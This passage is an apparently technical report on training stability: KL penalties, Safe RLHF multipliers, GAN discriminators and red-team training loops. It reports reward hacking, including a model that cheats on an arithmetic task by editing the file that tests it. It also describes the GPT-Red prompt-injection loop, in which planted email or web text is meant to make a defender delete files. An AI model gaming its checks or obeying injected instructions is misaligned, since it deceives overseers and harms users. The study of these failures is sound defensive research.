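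The KL penalty may still matter over longer runs. *AGPO* found that without it, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps. Lambert reports that in TMax, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. When the reward comes from a learned model, a policy trained without the penalty may learn to produce degenerate text that scores well. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* gives the example of answers full of exclamation marks or emojis.

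A policy trained without a penalty on distance from the reference can still be restrained in other ways. In long tasks with many tool calls, the policy that generated the data can differ from the one being updated, because training has moved on or because the two run on different software. Lambert reports that TMax became less stable beyond 10 turns per task, while runs with fewer than 5 turns had no such instability. Recent methods therefore discard the gradient from tokens on which the two versions differ too much. They limit the same kind of divergence that Schulman and colleagues controlled, which depends little on earlier updates, and a fixed threshold keeps no running total that could cause overshoot.

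### A steady KL with the wrong reward

Even perfect KL control sets only how far the policy moves from the reference, so training may still push the policy to exploit errors in the reward. Gao and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with a larger "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, that stood in for human judgment. As KL grew, the training reward kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

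In these experiments, a fixed KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, but did not change the score the policy achieved at a given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Their fitted curve can be used to compare the harm from an oscillating KL with the harm from a badly chosen target. The gold score is d(u − w ln d), where d is the square root of KL and u and w are positive constants. When d is m times its best value, the score is m(1 − ln m) times its peak. If the target is exactly right and KL follows the simulated run above, the gold score would be about 13% below its peak when KL is 2.4 times the target, and about 3% below when KL is 0.6 times the target. A steady controller with a target four times too high would hold the gold score 39% below its peak. Choosing the target well may thus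 matter more than removing a moderate oscillation.

A low KL target isn't always safe either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, meaning that extreme scores are not too rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping the KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme scores are errors, those policies may be no better than the reference model.

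Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly gets a score of 1,000, and the policy learns to give such answers 1% of the time. The average reward rises by about 10, but KL is only about 0.08, below the target of 0.15 in the recent runs. The other 99% of answers can stay as they were, so neither the KL curve nor a small sample of answers would look alarming.

Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models mostly appeared to have light tails, so this extreme case may not apply to them. They argue that future rewards could have heavier tails and recommend using bounded or light-tailed rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also changes the reward instead of penalising KL. It adds a bonus that allows for errors in the learned reward, and the best version of the method reached a peak gold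 score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. That version still uses KL to decide how much error to allow for as training proceeds, so it replaces the adaptive penalty with another adaptive setting, whose stability would need separate testing.

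## What happens when a language model is trained under a learned safety cost?

Constrained training of a language model updates the multiplier λ by the same rule used for simulated robots, but it includes a KL penalty and uses a neural network to estimate the cost. The KL penalty adds curvature to the policy's objective, which damps oscillation. Separately, the network may measure harm inaccurately, so λ can settle when the model meets the limit on measured harm but not on actual harm.

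### How Safe RLHF sets its penalty

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. Crowdworkers ranked answers by harmfulness and also labelled each one as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained the cost model on both kinds of judgment so that harmful answers would score above zero and harmless ones below.

Safe RLHF limits the average safety cost across answers because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the ideal, which is a cost below zero for every answer. Some answers can therefore be harmful even when the average meets the limit. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

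Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d).

Each update changes λ by roughly αλ² times the excess cost, so the integral gain depends on λ. With the first-round step size of α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.05 or from 4 to 4.9, but only from 0.1 to 0.1005. The penalty therefore responds slowly after a long safe spell, when λ is small, and is prone to overshoot after a long unsafe one. The rule also uses a moving average of the cost, which adds lag.

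The policy's objective is better protected against a large λ. Like Stooke and colleagues, Dai and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ. They also split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost. The policy then maximises the average of

(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL.

The weights on reward and cost add up to 1, and the weight on the KL penalty stays at 0.05 with β set to 0.1, so even a very large λ can push the policy only a limited distance from the reference model.

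### What three rounds of training showed

Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% after three rounds. Human ratings imply that the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains can't all be attributed to λ, because each round also used newly collected preferences, and from the second round the researchers added prompts from their own attacks on the model. The reference model also changed each round, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved within a round but not across all three.

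Dai and colleagues plotted λ and the smoothed cost for the first round, and they describe λ falling once the model met its limit. Under their rule, λ falls only while the smoothed cost is below the limit, so the cost had overshot its target, on the safe side, before the penalty eased. One round is too little to show whether such swings usually die out.

Safe RLHF also compares its adaptive penalty weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more sacrificed one objective for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still lost to the adaptive method. This is surprising, because a policy fully trained at the correct fixed weight should match the policy that the adaptive method is looking for. The advantage may come from the path that training took, from the seven weights missing the correct value, or from differences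 in how the two objectives were scaled.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within its safety cost limit.

### A toy problem with two answers

Li and colleagues illustrate the instability with a model that chooses between an unsafe answer with a reward of 1 and a safe answer with a reward of 0. The probability p of the unsafe answer may be at most 0.3. The reference model chooses the unsafe answer 30% of the time, so it is already the best policy. The KL coefficient is 0.05, and both players use a step size of 0.6.

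Let w be the log-odds of the unsafe answer minus their value under the reference model, so that p = 0.3 when w = 0. The policy takes natural gradient steps, which measure a step by how much it changes the output probabilities. The plain updates are then

w ← w + 0.6(1 − λ − 0.05w) and λ ← max(0, λ + 0.6(p − 0.3)).

Both stop changing at p = 0.3 and λ = 1. The simultaneous updates below start from the reference model with λ = 0.

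| Update | Probability of the unsafe answer | λ (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 2.32 |
| 21 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0 |

After 30 updates the run is almost back where it started, and it then roughly repeats the same cycle. A run that starts close to the solution ends up in a similar cycle, because small errors grow by about 2.3% per update until λ reaches its minimum of zero.

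The KL penalty provides some damping here, but not enough for a multiplier that updates this fast. Near the solution, p changes by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 per unit of w, and simultaneous updates converge only if the multiplier's step size is below 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24.

Li and colleagues keep the large steps and make both players optimistic. Each update has four parts:

1. Take a trial policy step, using the previous trial value of λ.
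2. Take a trial λ step, using the cost of the previous trial policy.
3. Return to the actual policy and update it, using the new trial λ.
4. Return to the actual λ and update it, using the cost of the new trial policy.

The eigenvalues near the solution show how much each change to the plain rule contributes.

| Update rule, with step sizes of 0.6 | Change in error per update |
|---|---|
| Plain, both players at once | Grows by 2.3% |
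| Plain, λ responds to the new policy | Shrinks by 1.5% |
| Optimistic λ only, both players at once | Shrinks by 1.3% |
| Optimistic λ only, λ responds to the new policy | Shrinks by 5.4% |
| Li and colleagues' four-part rule | Shrinks by 5.8% |

The plain baseline failed to converge, which matches the first row. Having the players take turns would have stabilised it, but slowly. Combining this with an optimistic λ is almost as fast as the full method and needs no trial policy.

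### What the theorem guarantees

For policies that can represent any distribution over answers, Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges exponentially:

KL(π*‖π_t) + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ Mρ^(t−1),

where π* is the best policy within the limit, M is a constant and ρ is below 1. With several limits, the second term adds up the squared errors in all the multipliers. The theorem makes three assumptions. Some policy must meet every limit with room to spare, rewards and costs must be bounded, and the reference model must give every allowed answer at least some minimum probability. That minimum is extremely small for a language model. Even an answer of 100 tokens that each had a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

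Updates to real networks are inexact, so the guarantee for them includes an error that never disappears. After long training, the bound approaches 2/(1 − ρ) times a term that depends on the error in each policy update and on the minimum probability. If ρ is 0.999, convergence is slow and that term is multiplied by 2,000, so even small errors have a large effect on the bound.

The result for networks also assumes that small changes in the weights have a limited effect on log-probabilities and that each step is close to an exact natural gradient step. Larger batches reduce the sampling error but don't remove the mismatch between a step in the network's weights and the ideal step in answer probabilities. Nobody knows how large the remaining error would be for a full-sized language model, so the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for the safety of any particular model.

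### The test on a 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues then trained the same Alpaca model with Dai and colleagues' first-round reward and cost models. They simplified the four-part rule by using ordinary PPO for the policy and making only the update of ln λ optimistic. The optimistic run met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the plain run became less safe. After training, the optimistic model also scored better than the plain one on both reward and safety.

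They deliberately chose step sizes that would destabilise the plain method. The policy's learning rate was about five times Dai and colleagues' value, and the multiplier's step size was 12 to 50 times theirs. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method remains stable with larger step sizes, but not whether optimism helps at ordinary ones. It may help much less there, because the optimistic update is a PI controller with K_P equal to K_I, and the robot experiments suggested that this ratio provides little damping when a swing lasts hundreds of updates. A controller with a larger K_P would be a natural comparison.

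The models that scored the finished policies had also been used to train them. A policy that had learned to exploit the models' errors would still score well, so the result is evidence about optimisation but only weak evidence about how harmful people would find the answers.

### Solving for λ before training

A KL penalty with a fixed β makes it possible to avoid the game altogether. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the fact that the fully trained policy for any λ has a closed form:

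π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp[(R − λC)/β].

It reweights the reference model's answers, favouring those with high reward and low cost. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the function D(λ) from the discussion of full training:

D(λ) = λd + β × average over prompts of ln(average over reference answers of exp[(R − λC)/β]).

D is convex and smooth, and its only unknown is λ. The method samples answers from the reference model once, scores them, and finds the λ that minimises D. It then trains the language model once with that λ fixed. Since λ doesn't change in response to the policy, the two can't oscillate.

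Huang and colleagues tested the predictions by training eight models with different values of λ. They predicted how much safer each model would score than the reference, using 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each. At λ = 0.75, they predicted an improvement of 2.82, and the 95% interval for the measured improvement was 2.49 to 3.07. Six of the eight predictions fell within their intervals, and the other two models scored slightly safer than predicted. Because the measurements used the same cost model as the predictions, they test whether training reached the intended policy but give little evidence about whether the cost model was right.

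The method gives up the ability to adjust λ during training, so it can't compensate if the network doesn't reach the closed-form policy. A small β makes this riskier. In the toy problem, the fully trained policy gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time at λ = 1, but 54% at λ = 0.95 and 14% at λ = 1.05.

The estimate of λ also depends on how well the sample covers the reference model's answers. Huang and colleagues found that the estimate was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict limits. One likely reason is that a strict limit relies on answers that the reference model rarely gives, and a small sample contains too few of them.

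Each model took about 15 hours to train on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues compare this with 20 hours on a more powerful processor for another constrained method. They estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, because Dai and colleagues didn't report a running time.

### Near-complete training and preference pairs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that one-shot methods don't find the best policy a real network can represent. Their method returns to the feedback loop but trains the language model almost fully for each λ before changing λ. They prove that this method finds an optimal policy up to an error that depends on what the network can represent.

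This approach takes more computation because every change in λ requires another long training run. The step size still matters, as it did with entropy regularisation. In the toy problem, full training with a multiplier step size of 0.6 would make the policy jump back and forth across the limit, whereas a step size of 0.24 would remove nearly all of a small error in λ in one update.

Constrained preference optimisation avoids reinforcement learning. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the reference model. Li and colleagues describe some constrained versions that reweight or rebuild the pairs whenever λ changes. Others try several fixed values of λ, or mark any unsafe answer as the worse of its pair.

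These methods need less compute and are often more stable, but stored pairs provide less information about the answers a model gives after training has changed it. Versions that keep updating λ can still oscillate. Huang and colleagues point out that one of them doesn't stop λ from falling below zero, and a negative λ could reward harmful answers.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix λ but apply it only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

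J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d).

This penalty disappears once the cost falls to the limit, whereas Dai and colleagues' fixed weights kept rewarding lower cost even after a model had become safe. λ therefore only has to be large enough. In the toy problem, any λ comfortably above 1 makes p = 0.3 the best choice.

Pandit and colleagues present a proof that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, choosing λ ≥ R_max/ε keeps the excess cost below ε. The threshold appears to be too low by a factor of two. Exceeding the cost limit could raise the reward from −R_max to R_max, a gain of 2R_max, so the penalty per unit of excess cost has to be at least 2R_max/ε. The stated threshold is correct if rewards can't be negative. Their experiments use a moderate λ chosen without reference to R_max, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the trained models.

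The penalty is not smooth at the limit. In the toy problem with λ = 1.5 and a policy step size of 0.6, p rises whenever it is at or below the limit and falls whenever it is above, so it keeps moving between about 0.24 and 0.44. But no running total builds up, and cutting the policy's step size to a tenth narrows the range to about 0.29 to 0.31. Noise could also wrongly switch the penalty on or off when the cost is close to the limit.

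*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a closely related method that restricts the multiplier λ to values between zero and a maximum. It tests this method on Pythia-70m, a language model with only 70 million parameters. If λ always took the value that hurt the policy most, it would be at the maximum when the cost was above the limit and at zero when the cost was below it. The penalty would then be identical to Pandit and colleagues', with their λ set to the maximum.

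*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the model approaches a limit. This also avoids the interaction with an adaptive λ, but it tends to keep the model further inside the limit than necessary, which reduces reward somewhat.

### Comparisons that depend on one cost model

All of these comparisons come from papers that propose one of the competing methods, so none is independent. Several also share models or prompts. For example, Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used the reproduced Alpaca model, Dai and colleagues' cost model and the same set of prompts. Agreement between such studies could partly reflect shared errors.

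Pandit and colleagues argue that the cost model has a systematic error. If annotators rank five harmless answers, the cost model learns from ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push the cost of the least cautious harmless answer above zero. The paper also gives examples in which the cost model reacts to keywords. In one, it rated a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe. Even with a stable λ, training would then penalise the language model for explaining why it refused.

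Pandit and colleagues' method trains a cost model on safety labels alone. Human evaluators preferred answers from their method in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so this result doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. They also criticise Lagrangian methods for lacking a guarantee for each answer, but their own constraint covers only the average.

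Another approach drops the fitted models and uses human preferences directly during training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach and proves convergence at a polynomial rate. People then have to read answers from unfinished policies, including ones randomly altered to estimate the gradient, so answers that violate the safety limits could affect them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the altered ones, to meet the limits, and proves that its method achieves this with high probability.

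## What does GAN training show about enforcers that are networks?

A multiplier λ can go wrong only by being too high or too low. In a GAN the enforcer is the discriminator, a network with millions of parameters that judges the generator's output, and it can go wrong in more ways. It can overfit by memorising the real examples in its training set. Because it trains mostly on the generator's latest output, it can also forget how to detect flaws that the generator has corrected, and those flaws may later return undetected.

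A discriminator can become so accurate that the generator learns almost nothing from it. Let P be the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated image being real. In the original game, the generator minimizes log(1 − P). The slope of that loss with respect to the discriminator's score (the log-odds of P) has size P, so at P = 0.001 the generator receives a thousandth of the maximum signal. The common alternative is to minimize −log P, whose slope has size 1 − P, or 0.999 at the same P. This restores the signal, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

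### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to one parameter per player. Every real data point sits at 0, and the generator always outputs the point θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, with higher scores for points that look fake. The discriminator raises, and the generator lowers,

L = f(ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

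With very small steps, the players move at the rates

θ̇ = −f′(ψθ)ψ and ψ̇ = f′(ψθ)θ.

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where f′ is 1/2. Nearby, the rates are therefore −ψ/2 and θ/2. A solution that changes like e^(st) must satisfy sθ = −ψ/2 and sψ = θ/2, which gives

s² = −1/4, so s = ±i/2.

These eigenvalues have zero real part, so the swings neither grow nor shrink. Near its equilibrium, the Dirac-GAN behaves like the bilinear game at half speed. The quantity θ² + ψ² stays constant even far from the equilibrium.

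When θ is positive, the discriminator tilts to penalise positive points, which pushes the generator towards 0. The tilt is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. At θ = 0, L is the same for every value of ψ, so the discriminator gets no gradient to flatten it even when the generator is perfect.

Training the discriminator more often doesn't stop the circling. Mescheder and colleagues show that when the players take turns, each making one or more updates with step size h, the pair keeps circling as long as (h/2) × √(discriminator updates × generator updates) is at most 2, and diverges above that. With five discriminator updates per generator update instead of one, each round covers about 2.2 times as much of the circle.

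This failure occurs only when the data lie on a thin surface within the space of possible outputs. Images probably do, since random changes to pixels almost never produce another realistic picture. For data spread over the whole space, an earlier proof showed that ordinary GAN training converges when it starts near the equilibrium.

### How a gradient penalty adds friction

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for the squared slope of its score. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so a penalty of weight k costs (k/2)ψ² and changes the discriminator's rate to

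ψ̇ = θ/2 − kψ.

Combining this with θ̇ = −ψ/2 gives the weight on a spring again:

θ̈ + kθ̇ + θ/4 = 0, with eigenvalues s = −k/2 ± ½√(k² − 1).

Any positive k gives both eigenvalues a negative real part. At k = 0.1, each swing is about 73% as large as the last, and at k = 1, the generator reaches the data without swinging. At k = 10, one eigenvalue is −0.025, so the error takes about 28 time units to halve. For k up to 1, simultaneous updates with step size h converge only if h is below 4k.

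Ding and colleagues' quadratic penalty on λ has the same form, but it shifts the solution because the correct λ usually isn't zero. The correct discriminator is flat, so a penalty on its slope adds damping without moving the equilibrium. That advantage depends on a generator that can reproduce the data exactly, which the convergence proof also assumes.

Mescheder and colleagues classified the GAN variants of the time by whether training converges from a start near the equilibrium:

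| Variant | Data spread over the whole space | Data on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | No | No |
| WGAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Yes | No |
| Noise added to real and generated data | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty pulling the slope towards zero, on real data (R1), generated data (R2) or both | Yes | Yes |

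A WGAN caps the discriminator's slope. In the Dirac-GAN, the best slope then jumps from one extreme to the other as θ crosses 0, and a fixed number of discriminator updates can't track that jump. WGAN-GP pulls the slope towards 1, so the discriminator keeps pushing a generator that is already perfect. WGAN-GP had still worked well in practice, and Mescheder and colleagues left the reason to later research.

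In their own tests, unregularised training quickly failed on two large image datasets, whereas training with R1 was stable. On simple two-dimensional data, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than no regularisation.

### Mode collapse in a stable run

The failure on those image datasets was mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output found in the data. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) attributes it to poor local equilibria, where the discriminator's score often changes sharply around some real examples. The paper's method, DRAGAN, penalises those sharp changes.

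*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the loss. The usual loss trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can move all its images just across it and ignore most of the data. A relativistic loss instead compares the discriminator's score for each generated image with its score for a real one, which in effect places a boundary near every real image.

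They tested both losses on data with 1,000 equally common kinds of image:

| Loss | Penalty on real images only (R1) | Penalty on real and generated images (R1 + R2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Diverged | Stable, 693 kinds produced |
| Relativistic | Diverged | Stable, all 1,000 kinds produced |

R1 failed here despite its convergence proof, which covers only training that starts near the equilibrium. Early in training, the discriminator can memorise the real images and keep its slope low on them while its slope on generated images explodes. Varying R1's weight between 0.1 and 100 did not help.

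In the run that produced 693 kinds, the loss curve was stable even though the generator had dropped almost a third of the data. In safety training, a policy trained against a discriminator could likewise settle into a few safe-looking answers, and a steady reward curve wouldn't reveal it.

### Other early remedies

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gave each player its own learning rate. Its proof relies on the separation of timescales described earlier, with the discriminator as the faster player. The proof also assumes that the discriminator has a best response and that this response changes smoothly. That assumption fails in the Dirac-GAN, because a steeper discriminator is always better unless θ is exactly 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not help there.

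Separate learning rates did help on real images. Heusel and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images as an image classifier represents them. A lower FID is better. On photographs of bedrooms, separate rates lowered the best FID from 70.4 to 57.5 in one GAN design and from 20.5 to 9.5 in another. In the first design, all eight runs with a shared rate diverged.

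However, the generator's learning rate in that design was ten times the discriminator's, which looks like the reverse of what the proof requires. Heusel and colleagues answer that a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one player disturbs the other. That is a fair reply, but it means the theorem gives little guidance on which rates to choose. Some of the gain may also come simply from having two rates to tune.

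Optimistic steps remove the circling in the Dirac-GAN without any penalty, because the game is bilinear near its equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues cite experiments where optimistic and related methods improved real GANs. They also cite Yazıcı and colleagues, who found that averaging over training worked well for many GAN designs. As in the bilinear game, averaging can improve the model the developer keeps, but the players keep circling.

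Two papers propose ways to escape cycles. The first, *Escaping limit cycles* (Pethick, Latafat and colleagues, 2023), modifies an extragradient method that takes a long trial step and then a shorter real one. On the small game with two limit cycles described earlier, the original method gets trapped on the outer cycle. The modified version sets the length of the trial step from the local curvature and reaches the solution. It converges if the trial step γ satisfies γ + 2ρ > 0, where a negative ρ measures how far the updates can point away from the solution. The further they can point away, the longer the trial step must be, but the guarantee is lost if the step is too long for the local curvature. The evidence consists of proofs and small games, so it doesn't show that the method would get a large GAN out of a cycle.

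Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration*, also take a trial step, and use the change in the gradient to push the players towards the centre of their orbit. They prove convergence only for bilinear games. They tested the method on GANs using handwritten digits and a mixture of eight Gaussians, and present the results as pictures. On a simple quadratic game, the alternating version of their method diverged at settings where plain gradient descent-ascent converged.

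### GAN stability in 2025 and 2026

GANs are much easier to train than they were in 2018. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues used their stable loss in StyleGAN2, a standard image GAN, removed most of its special tricks and modernised its networks. Its FID on a dataset of faces improved from 3.78 to 2.75. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports reliable training from small to very large models, using learning rates adjusted to network width and extra supervision at intermediate layers. But *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) notes that GANs have often scaled less well than diffusion models, which build an image over many steps.

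GANs are now used to compress a diffusion model into a one-step generator. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) does this with an adversarial loss alone. Its discriminator passes an image through a frozen vision network, then randomly mixes the resulting features before feeding them to the trainable layers. Earlier designs chose the random mixing once and kept it fixed.

With a fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly deteriorated. The discriminator's scores did not reflect this decline, because the gap between its scores for real and generated images stayed large. When the researchers switched to a new random mixing, that gap fell from about 5 to about 0. Yet a simple classifier could separate real from generated images more easily under a new mixing than under the old one. The generator had apparently corrected the flaws that the old mixing exposed and kept the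 others.

Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented most of the decline:

| Discriminator | Best FID |
|---|---|
| Plain Transformer layers | Collapsed |
| Layers with limited sensitivity to their input, fixed mixing | 14.54 |
| The same, with image augmentation against overfitting | 14.38 to 14.46 |
| The same, with redrawn mixing instead of augmentation | 12.08 |
| Redrawn mixing and a gradient penalty on every score | 11.03 |

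The method in the last row modifies the penalty for discriminators that give many scores per image. The usual penalty applies to the slope of the average score, so slopes of +10 and −10 cancel and add nothing to the penalty. The modified penalty applies to the slope of each score separately, so both count.

Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the table understates how much quality fell later under a fixed mixing. A larger vision network also made the FID worse (16.33 against 12.08), so a stronger enforcer is not automatically better. *ROAD* attributes the worse FID to the balance between the two players, which redrawing improves but does not fully fix.

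### Language models trained against a discriminator

In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes back through the image to the generator and gives the direction in which to change each pixel. A language model samples discrete tokens, and the gradient can't pass through the sampling step. The discriminator can only score a finished answer, or parts of it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

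*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines such a score with an automatic check. An answer that fails the check gets zero reward, and one that passes gets a reward equal to the discriminator's probability that it came from the demonstrations. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy.

In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, an arithmetic puzzle, the model can cheat by editing the file that tests its solution. When trained by reinforcement learning on the test result alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the model.

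That explanation also implies that the reward can push the policy back towards cheating, because a tenth of the demonstrations cheated too. An ideal discriminator scores a type of answer by its share of the demonstrations divided by the sum of its shares in both sources. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, a cheating answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one scores 0.64. If only 1% cheat, a cheating answer scores 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, so the reward is again higher for cheating. A real discriminator may not react this way to answers it rarely sees, but the cheating rate might not stay low in a longer run.

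In the same study, the discriminator relied heavily on length when it read whole stories, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated widely during training. This resembles a Dirac-GAN in which θ is the difference in length between the policy's stories and human ones. Replacing the whole stories with short descriptions of plot, style and tone in the discriminator's input made training more stable and raised the reward. Damani and colleagues say they reduced instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

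*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a model that plays chords along with a person. Each discriminator update changes the reward, which destabilises the policy. The method therefore ties those updates to a moving average of the discriminator's reward over the last three policy updates.

### Which GAN fixes carry over to text

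Gradient penalties lose much of their original purpose on text, because there are no points between tokens and the policy doesn't follow the discriminator's gradient. Weight decay might still provide their damping effect, since it works on any discriminator and is identical to the gradient penalty on ψ in the Dirac-GAN. Separate learning rates, optimistic steps and weight averaging don't require a gradient through the text either. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a model to grade reasoning steps against a generator, proves convergence for optimistic steps with regularisation but leaves stability at large scale as an open problem.

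A policy needs a different remedy for a vanishing signal because it learns from differences between scores. The original GRPO divides those differences by their spread within a group of answers. If an overconfident discriminator gives every answer almost the same score, the division magnifies tiny differences, and the policy may learn from noise where an image generator would barely change. The music model's reward, −log(1 − D), causes another problem because it grows without limit as the discriminator's probability D approaches 1. Damani and colleagues use D itself, partly because unbounded rewards make policy updates noisier.

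*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips the rewards for individual tokens. It also takes several discriminator steps per policy step, because an undertrained discriminator gives noisy rewards that the policy can exploit. The Dirac-GAN suggests that these extra steps alone won't damp a cycle. The method also keeps a replay buffer of earlier answers, which should reduce the discriminator's forgetting.

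The drawback of a replay buffer is that old outputs make the discriminator respond late. In the Dirac-GAN with k = 0.1, the swings start to grow if the average age of the outputs the discriminator trains on exceeds about 0.42 time units, a thirtieth of a cycle. With k at 0.5 or more, no amount of this lag makes them grow. A long buffer therefore probably needs a more strongly regularised discriminator.

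Developers can also stop updating the enforcer. *STORM* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite search queries, replaces the jointly trained discriminator of earlier work with a fixed measure of quality. According to the paper, one way of using a learned discriminator tends to destabilise training once the scores saturate. A fixed measure removes the feedback loop, but the policy can exploit the measure's errors for as long as training lasts, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments with a fixed reward model.

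## Do red-team training loops converge or cycle?

A red-team attacker is an enforcer that writes text instead of scoring it. Published training loops look more like arms races with lasting gains than cycles, but only one of the four systems discussed here was published with a test that can distinguish the two.

### How the loop works

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, mainly practises prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in text that the defender will read while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. Each round has six steps:

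1. Choose a defender, a task for it, a place where an outsider's text could appear, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender delete files.
2. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, revise them and submit one.
3. Check that a real outsider could have made this attack. An invalid attack earns zero.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and still finished the task.
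6. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Once the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning reward and the attacker has to find another. In an arms race the replacement is new, whereas in a cycle it is an old attack that the defender has forgotten how to resist.

### Telling an arms race from a cycle

The attack success rate during training measures only the current attacker against the current defender, and it can hover around 50% whether the loop is converging or cycling. To tell the two apart, a developer can save both models at several points and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. The tables below show invented attack success rates in percent.

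An arms race:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Attacker 2 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Attacker 3 | 85 | 70 | 50 |

A cycle:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Attacker 2 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Attacker 3 | 10 | 90 | 50 |

The training curve shows only the diagonal, which is the same in both tables. In the arms race, each new attacker beats every defender more often than the last attacker did, and each new defender resists every attacker better. In the cycle, defender 3 has lost the resistance to attacker 1 that defender 2 had learned, so attacker 1's success rate rises from 10% against defender 2 to 90% against defender 3.

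The cycle can continue indefinitely. Defender 1 resists attacker 3 best, so further training against attacker 3 may lead back to something like defender 1, which attacker 2 beats 90% of the time. The recurrence theorems discussed earlier describe this kind of motion in games like rock-paper-scissors.

Real tables probably contain both patterns. One way to measure the mix is to predict each entry from general strength alone, by adding the attacker's average to the defender's average and subtracting the overall average. In the arms-race table, every prediction is within 5 points of the actual entry. In the cycle table, every prediction is 50, and six of the nine are wrong by 40 points.

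With 100 attempts per entry, each entry has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small reversals could easily be noise. The table also covers only attacks that the saved attackers can produce. A defender could improve against all of them and still fail against other attacks, so developers also need to test it on held-out attacks.

### What GPT-Red's training showed

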